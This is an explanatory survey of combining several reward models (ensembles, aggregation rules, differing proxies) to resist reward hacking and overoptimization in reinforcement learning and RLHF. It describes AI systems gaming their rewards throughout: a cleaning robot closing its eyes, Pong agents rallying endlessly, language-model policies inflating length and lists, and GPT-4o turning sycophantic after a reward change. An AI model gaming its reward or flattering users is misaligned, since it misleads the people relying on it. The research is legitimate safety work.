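# Combining several reward functions to resist reward hacking

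## The 2016 proposal and the problem it addresses

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a numerical score for its behavior, and learns to get higher scores. The rule or model that produces the score is the reward function. Designers can rarely write down what they want in a form a computer can evaluate, so the reward function is usually a proxy, something measurable that only partly matches their aim. Training optimizes only the proxy, so where it differs from the aim, the system may earn a high reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. One proposed defense is to score the same behavior with several reward functions and combine the scores, in the hope that a trick that works on one will fail on another.

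*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists combining several reward functions among several defenses against reward hacking, and illustrates the problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes instead of cleaning. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes first. If the designer notices that good cleaning usually goes with heavy use of bleach and rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The last case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

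The robot's closing its eyes has a more basic cause. Its task depends on the state of the office, but it can check that state only through imperfect sensors, so any practical reward depends on what the sensors report. Capping the reward does not help here, as Amodei and colleagues point out, because a robot with its eyes closed can get the ordinary maximum reward, which a cap still allows.

### The "Multiple Rewards" entry

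The paper offers ten approaches to reward hacking, all described as preliminary. One of them, "Multiple Rewards", is four sentences long. It proposes that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack and more robust. The rewards can be different physical implementations of the same mathematical function or "different proxies for the ...". They can be combined by taking the average, the minimum or quantiles such as the median, or by some other rule. According to the paper, some bad behaviors may still affect all the reward functions in a correlated manner.

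Amodei and colleagues give no further detail on the proposal and report no experiment on it. The experiments they suggest for reward hacking in general use simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception. The entry cites only a textbook chapter on multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several conflicting goals. Classical methods in that field combine the goals into a single number, while evolutionary methods keep them separate and search for good compromises. These are ways to combine objectives, but whether a combination resists a system that is searching for flaws is a separate question.

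The robot shows how much depends on the kind of redundancy. A second camera on the robot's head is another physical implementation of the same function. It protects against a cracked lens or a software fault in the first camera, and does nothing if the robot shuts both. A sensor that weighs the dust collected is a different proxy, and closed eyes do not move it. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the camera and the dust sensor might combine like this:

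| Behavior | Camera | Dust sensor | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the office | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Closes its eyes and does nothing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Closes its eyes, spills dust and collects it again | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under either rule, the robot now does better by cleaning than by only closing its eyes. Spilling dust with open eyes would lower the camera score, and closing the eyes without collecting anything leaves the dust score at zero, so each hack does poorly on one of the two reward functions. But a robot that closes its eyes while spilling and collecting dust scores well on both, as the last row shows. The defense therefore works only if no single behavior, however elaborate, scores well on every reward function while failing at the task. The merging rule must also give a single low score enough weight that hacking earns less reward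 than doing the task.

### Reward models for language models

For a robot one can at least imagine adding a sensor. The quality of a chatbot's answer has no obvious sensor, and the usual proxy is itself a neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

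P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

The predicted probability that people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer people chose.

Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward model has no natural zero, which matters when merging scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, therefore describes shifting the scores so that answers written by its labelers average zero. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of people who had supplied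 their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. On ordinary answers, the reward models came close to the level at which people agree with one another.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model draws n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user. The language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, adjusting its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model under training is the policy, and its reward normally includes a charge for drifting from the model it started as:

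R(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and c sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to the text on which the reward model trained.

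KL divergence is also a rough measure of how hard a method has optimized. For best-of-n, researchers commonly compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this expression is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many samples one draws. The formula is close when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice.

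### Overoptimization

A reward model that predicts ordinary comparisons well can still fail when a policy is optimized against it, because optimization leads the policy to unusual answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an experiment in which labelers compared human-written summaries with summaries from a range of policies, all trained against one reward model with KL penalties of varying strength. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples of such failures in language models: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but reaches a wildly wrong answer.

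Human judgments are too expensive for measuring this in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters whose scores count as the truth by definition. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. When they optimized against a proxy, its score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call the stretch after the peak overoptimization.

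With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-n a little algebra puts the peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β, and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Halving β would double both the distance one can safely travel and the improvement at the peak. The formula also passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran best-of-n out to 60,000 samples.

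Larger proxies had smaller β. More data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

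Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Selecting on the proxy would then partly select for noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Averaging several reward models should cancel such noise. To prevent the fall as well, the models would have to make different mistakes about unfamiliar answers, and models that all learned to prefer longer answers from the same data will make the same mistake.

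The gold-model setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want, a limit its designers acknowledge. An ensemble that does well on this test has dealt with only the first gap.

The obvious alternative to more reward models is more data, but recent work suggests that even a large increase in data brings only a small gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable improvement grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, this means that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the improvement by about a tenth. In their simplified model, the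 upper limit on improvement applies to any method of turning the comparisons into a reward, so several reward models trained on the same comparisons cannot exceed it. An ensemble could still come closer to the limit than a single proxy does, or keep its gains for longer as optimization continues.

### An ensemble in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues, 2017) described the first prominent system to learn rewards from human comparisons with deep networks, and that system already used an ensemble. It trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. The system used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit three reward predictors. Each trained on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full database, so some comparisons appeared several times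 in a sample and others not at all. The system normalized each predictor's output separately, because the formula does not fix a zero point for rewards, and trained the agent to maximize the average of the three.

The system used disagreement between the predictors only to choose which pairs of clips people would compare, never to lower the agent's reward. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each predictor forecast the human choice, and sent people the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. Their trial without an ensemble also switched to random pairs, so to isolate the value of averaging, it should be compared with the trial that kept the three predictors and chose pairs at random.

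Another of their trials comes closer to reward hacking. A program with access to the game's true reward made the comparisons in place of people. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and rallied endlessly. As described, the trial changed nothing else, so the average of three predictors was apparently still in place and did not prevent the hack. All three predictors had learned from the same early play. Christiano and colleagues recommended gathering fresh comparisons as the agent's behavior changed.

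The direct successor, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), picked clips at random instead of by disagreement, because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had brought no improvement and had slowed the reward model's updates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) returned to ensembles, using the gold-reward-model test to evaluate them as a defense against overoptimization in language models.

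## How several scores are merged into one

An aggregation rule turns the members' scores into the single number that training raises. Coste and colleagues compared three rules. If k members give an answer the scores r₁, …, rₖ, with mean r̄, the rules are

- the mean, r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k;
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, rₖ), which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus a variance penalty, r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. The constant λ sets how much disagreement costs.

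In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the median, the middle score when the members' scores are sorted.

Each rule rests on an assumption about which members are wrong. Taking the mean makes sense if errors are small or tend to cancel. If one of three members overrates an answer by 3 points, the mean rises by 1 point, so fooling a single member can still raise the merged score. The minimum guards only against overrating, because it always takes the lowest score, even when that score is wrong. The median works as long as fewer than half of the members are wrong, whether their scores are too high or too low. A variance penalty treats disagreement as a sign of error, no matter which members are right.

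An example with three members and invented scores shows the differences:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Median | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: exploits member 1 | 3.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: good, but member 3 wrongly rejects it | 2.0, 1.8, −0.5 | 1.10 | −0.50 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| D: bad, but all members overrate it | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

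Between A and B, the mean picks B, the exploit, while the other three rules pick A, the sound answer. Answer C is better than A, but the minimum and the variance penalty rank it below A because one member mistakenly scored it low. The mean gives B and C the same score, although B is a hack and C is a good answer. Answer D beats A under every rule. Because every member rates D above A, no other formula that rises with the members' scores would prevent this.

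The median looks best here only because at most one member misjudges each answer. If two members had overrated B, giving it scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.2, B would rank above A under every rule except the minimum. The variance penalty's ranking also depends on λ. Any value between about 0.28 and 0.39 ranks B below A and C above A, but finding that range requires knowing which answers are good.

Unlike the other rules, a variance penalty can lower the merged score when one member's score rises. This happens once that member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. In answer B, member 1 is 1.9 above the mean and the threshold at λ = 0.5 is 1, so training would push the policy away from the exploit, whereas the minimum and the median only stop rewarding it. The variance penalty also penalizes an answer whose merits only one member detects.

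Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula:

R = −t · log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/t)].

They imagine an adversary who can reweight the members' scores to make an answer look bad, but incurs a penalty for departing from equal weights. The constant t sets the strength of that penalty. As t grows, the weights stay closer to equal and R approaches the mean. As t approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and R approaches the minimum. In between, the leading correction to the mean is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2t). This correction is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but otherwise it can lower the result too much. With λ = 1, for example, answer B would get −0.71, although no member scored it below 0.1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance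 penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the further corrections are hard to estimate from so few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

### Putting the scores on one scale

All of this assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing from every member. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure that, because it leaves a free constant C(x) in each reward model's scores, which can differ for every prompt x. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if members have different constants, the minimum and the median are "meaningless".

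In the example, subtracting 3 from every score that member 1 gives on this prompt changes none of its predictions, because it still puts B ahead of A by 2.4. But A now scores −2.4, 0.7 and 0.5, while B scores 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. The minimum and the variance penalty both switch from A to B. The median still favors A, but other shifts can change it. Adding 5 to member 2's original scores and subtracting 5 from member 3's would leave member 1 in the middle for both answers, and B would win. Only the mean always keeps the answers in the same order, because the constants move its value by the same amount for every answer to a prompt.

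Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding, for each pair of answers, a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant, so they need no such correction. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtract the score that the same reward model gives to a reference answer, which cancels C(x) exactly. Standardizing each member's scores over a whole dataset is not enough. Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it can leave offsets specific to a prompt, which look like disagreement about the answers. A variance penalty would therefore penalize these offsets.

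The scale of the scores also matters. A member whose scores vary more than the others' has more influence on the mean. If every member's scores double, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ tuned on one set of reward models may be wrong for another. Eisenstein and colleagues use a version that subtracts the standard deviation instead, which doubles along with the mean.

Recent reinforcement learning methods often draw a group of answers to each prompt and reward each answer by how far it scores above or below the group's average. Developers commonly combine several rewards by adding them up and then normalizing the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. With two answers and two pass/fail rewards, an answer that beats the other on both rewards gets the same training signal, 0.71, as an answer that beats it on one and ties on the other.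 Normalizing each reward within the group before adding gives 1.41 and 0.71 instead. This also removes any constant added to a reward for every answer to the same prompt, because the group's average is subtracted for each reward separately. However, a reward on which the answers barely differ then gets as much influence as one on which they differ widely.

### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues adopted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues used two versions of this data, one with all labels correct and one with 25% of them flipped to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

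They then trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In the main trials, each reward model had 44 million parameters. Best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, for 3,000 steps.

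Under best-of-n, all three rules beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty (with λ = 0.5) did not overoptimize in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final quality suffered. With noisy labels, the mean did best at an intermediate coefficient of 0.1. The conservative rules therefore helped under PPO largely by allowing a much weaker KL penalty.

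Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With clean labels, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled when the policy maximized their mean. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about two and a half times when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers that some members overrate, though a variance penalty would be expected to limit variance anyway.

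Ensembles with four or five members did noticeably better than those with three, with little difference between four and five. The gains persisted when the reward models were larger or had more data. But these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and randomly flipped labels are a mild form of noise because they don't favor any particular feature of an answer. Human annotators may have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

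The conservative rules have done less well in later comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the minimum worse overall, and in a 2026 test by Afrin and Shihab no rule selected better answers than the plain mean. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when developers collect new preference comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, a question Coste and colleagues had left open. They ran four rounds and tried both the mean and the minimum over the reward models from successive rounds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a little remained with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of handling the data.

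### Is the minimum safe?

Coste and colleagues are partly right in arguing that optimizing a policy against the minimum score will not lead to overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward.

If the merged score is the minimum of the individual scores, it never exceeds an answer's true value as long as at least one reward function scores that answer at or below its true value. This can be a different reward function for each answer. An answer with a merged score of 2 is then worth at least 2.

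But it does not follow that raising the minimum raises true quality. Take one answer that is worth 5 but gets 1 from its harshest critic, and another that is worth 2 and gets 2 from its harshest critic. Moving from the one to the other raises the merged score from 1 to 2 while the true value falls from 5 to 2. That is overoptimization, and the minimum never overestimated anything. What the condition does provide is a limit on the damage. If best-of-n picks answer y when the best candidate was y*, then

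true(y) ≥ min(y) ≥ min(y*),

so the loss is at most true(y*) − min(y*), the amount by which the harshest member underrates the best candidate.

Adding members therefore makes it more likely that at least one will not overrate a bad answer, but also that at least one will underrate a good one. If the members are right on average and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three scores is on average about 0.85 standard deviations below the true score, and the lowest of five about 1.16. An equal drop for all answers would do no harm, but the drop is larger where the members' errors are larger, so the minimum favors answers that are easy to judge over answers that may be better.

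The condition is also hard to meet, because it must hold for every answer the policy might reach, and optimization will find exceptions such as answer D. When Coste and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policy still overoptimized the minimum score. Either the minimum's underestimates pushed the policy toward worse answers, or the policy had found answers that all five members overrated.

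*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless applies the minimum to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data, corrects for the free constant, and weights each answer by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it.

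### Rewards that measure different things

The members of an ensemble like the one in 2023 all estimate the same quantity, so when their scores differ, at least one is wrong. Amodei and colleagues also considered different proxies for one informal aim, whose scores can legitimately differ. For example, an answer may be both helpful and harmful, and accurate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness will then give it very different scores.

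Developers usually combine such proxies in a weighted sum, which lets strength on one make up for weakness on another. Wang and colleagues give an example. One answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness. Another has a 45% chance on one of these and a 99% chance on the other. Their Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, so the sum does not distinguish them. Wang and colleagues propose adding

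log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ)

instead, where σ converts a lead in score into the probability of winning and rʳᵉᶠ is the score of the reference answer. The total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects, provided that the two judgments are independent for any given answer. That probability is 81% for the balanced answer and about 45% for the other. The logarithm also flattens out as an answer pulls ahead of the reference, so there is little to gain from driving one reward model's score to an extreme. When they trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, the new sum beat the ordinary one at every strength of KL penalty they tried.

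Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one almost regardless of the weights. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better than changing the weights. For example, brevity might be rewarded only if the answer is correct.

Both methods assume that each proxy is basically sound. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two sources that contradict each other. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always chooses cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives equal confidence that she prefers cake. At least one of these methods relies on a bad assumption about how her words or actions relate to her wishes.

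The textbook way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule. With θ for the true reward function and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two inferred ones,

p(θ | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ) · p(θ₁ | θ) · p(θ₂ | θ),

if the sources are independent given θ. When they conflict, every possible θ makes at least one of the two factors tiny. The product is close to zero everywhere, and rescaling it so that the probabilities sum to one inflates whatever happens to be left. Suppose that each source reports how much more Alice likes toast than cake, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and that the reports are +5 and −5. With no prior knowledge, Bayes' rule puts the answer at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. So the agent is now surer than either source was, and what it is sure of is that Alice hardly cares, which neither source suggested. The result would be equally confident if the reports had agreed.

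Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the agent fall back on a broader range of possible reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent that follows one reward function part of the time and the other the rest of the time, then infers a single reward function that would explain the mixed behavior. Repeating this with different mixtures produces a distribution over reward functions. They prove that acting on any reward function in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two original functions.

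This protection disappears where both sources share a mistake, because the method keeps whatever they agree on. A variant considers more possible reward functions by letting each feature's weight come from either source. In a toy kitchen, one reward function strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. Under the basic method, the agent should make dough, which both cake and toast require. The variant would have it leave the flour alone, because the high values for cake and toast might both be mistakes and pasta is made directly from flour. The variant protects better against errors in the sources but gives the agent less guidance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in this small simulated world, with an agent that could hold off on irreversible actions. Ordinary RLHF can't hold off in this way, because it needs a single number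 for each answer.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

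A weighted sum can easily produce this effect. If the existing signal subtracts 0.4 from an answer's score for flattery and a new one adds 0.5, flattery raises the total by 0.1, even though the existing signal hasn't changed. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights.) Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and tests with a small number of users had gone well. OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment and also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. The company had added the ratings to take better account of user feedback, not to prevent reward hacking.

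## How the reward models in an ensemble are made to differ

Merging scores removes only the part of the error that the members do not share. Suppose each of k members misjudges answers with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With five members and independent errors (ρ = 0), the typical error is 55% smaller than a single member's. With ρ = 0.8 it is only 8% smaller, and no number of extra members can bring the reduction above 11%. So the designer has to make the members differ, and there are four main ways to do it:

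- Fine-tuning seed. Developers make a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and training it further (fine-tuning it) on preference comparisons. Coste and colleagues varied only the random seed of this step.
- Training data. Each member can learn from its own sample of the comparisons, as in the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues.
- Pretraining seed. The members can start from language models that developers pretrained separately, with different initial weights and different samples of text.
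- Architecture. The members can start from different families of language model.

### A negative result in 2022

A variance penalty relies on members disagreeing where they are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether they do, using human comparisons of summaries. The members started as copies of one pretrained language model, usually with 417 million parameters, but each had its own randomly initialized scoring layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

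Gleave and Irving first used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to train on. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and kept the one on which the members' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

One experiment replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so the true preference probabilities were known and each error could be measured exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement among members and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. Training the members on different halves of the data made no significant difference.

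Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to the pretrained model, so they expected a trade-off between learning efficiently and identifying where a reward model is wrong. They did not test the idea by pretraining several models, and they studied only summarization.

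### Twenty-five reward models

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. For two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in a dialogue, the reward models learned from human preference comparisons. For the third, summarizing news articles factually, they learned from labels on whether one text follows from another.

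The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factuality, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The reward models diverged on answers that one of them had selected, and more so when their pretraining seeds differed. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points above a random summary. The average difference was 1.96 points when the scores came from reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when they came from models with a different one. Scoring with a model from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much apparent overrating (0.25 points) as scoring with one from a different run (0.53 points). Two reward models chose the same summary out of 64 43% of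 the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% of the time if they did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled summaries from the policy during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. It was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

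They then built ensembles of five reward models. With the largest reward models, the mean rule and best-of-64, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 90% of the time when the members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. In dialogue, with best-of-32, the corresponding figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

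The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on this data, to compare answers. Single reward models again did worst on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did significantly better than those with different fine-tuning seeds on summaries, but not in dialogue.

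For reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the T5 judge gave these average scores to policies trained with the mean rule and the weakest KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01):

| Parameters per reward model | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

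At 3 billion parameters the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same, although different pretraining seeds did better with the median (2.43 against 2.21). Different pretraining seeds had a clearer advantage in the middle row. There, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 caused overoptimization with a single reward model, where the score fell from 1.51 to 1.43, and with different fine-tuning seeds, where it fell from 1.66 to 1.56. With different pretraining seeds the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. At 220 million parameters even the ensemble with different pretraining seeds overoptimized, and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's scores.

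Ensembles of either kind helped only a little on factual summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when factuality is the only goal, every reward model favors the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the policies' answers changed, using an ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models that had different pretraining seeds and whose scores were averaged. They found five hacks that the ensemble did not prevent.

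In dialogue, the policy began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but the share among the policy's answers rose to roughly 50% under the ensemble. Three of the five members, each used alone to train a policy, raised it about as much. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. The factual summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them included numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

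These measure style, and a list is sometimes the better answer. But the policies' answers had moved far from anything in the preference data, and the merged score still rewarded them.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

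An example with invented numbers shows how this can defeat even the cautious rules. Suppose people slightly preferred longer summaries, and three members learned to add 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 points per extra word. For a summary 50 words longer than usual, they add 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points. The members disagree more as the summary grows, but all three scores keep rising, so the minimum rises too. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the combined score stops rising only at 450 extra words.

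Eisenstein and colleagues judge ensembles less favorably than Coste and colleagues do, partly because the two groups tested different things. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which can be consistently biased, instead of a gold reward model's labels, and they inspected the answers as well as the scores. They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty. Coste and colleagues tracked a policy during training, when it may not yet have reached the highest reward available at a given KL divergence.

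### Different model families

Five T5 models with different pretraining seeds still have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same kind of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with a more varied ensemble. A Qwen model learned to solve grade-school math problems without access to the correct answers. Its reward came from four language models, which scored each solution by the probability they assigned to the answer "Yes". Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the Qwen model itself.

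The average of the four judgments was a smoother reward than a single evaluator's judgment, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so three outside evaluators from different families did not prevent reward hacking. The test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of architecture, because the model under training supplied a quarter of the reward and the evaluators were general language models that had not been trained on preferences.

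### Cheaper designs

Pretraining a language model several times just to get different reward models takes a lot of compute. Even an ordinary ensemble of four took about four times as long as a single reward model, both to train and to score answers, in tests by Fu and Xue (*UMM-RM*, 2026). Researchers have therefore looked for designs that need less compute, most of which work by having the members share more.

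*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble whose members share everything except the last layer. One network, the backbone, turns an answer into a list of numerical features, and three separate linear layers, called heads, each turn those features into a score. The policy's reward is the lowest of the three scores. With a backbone of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 6.7 billion, this ensemble did about as well under PPO as three full reward models combined in the same way, and it needed less memory and training time.

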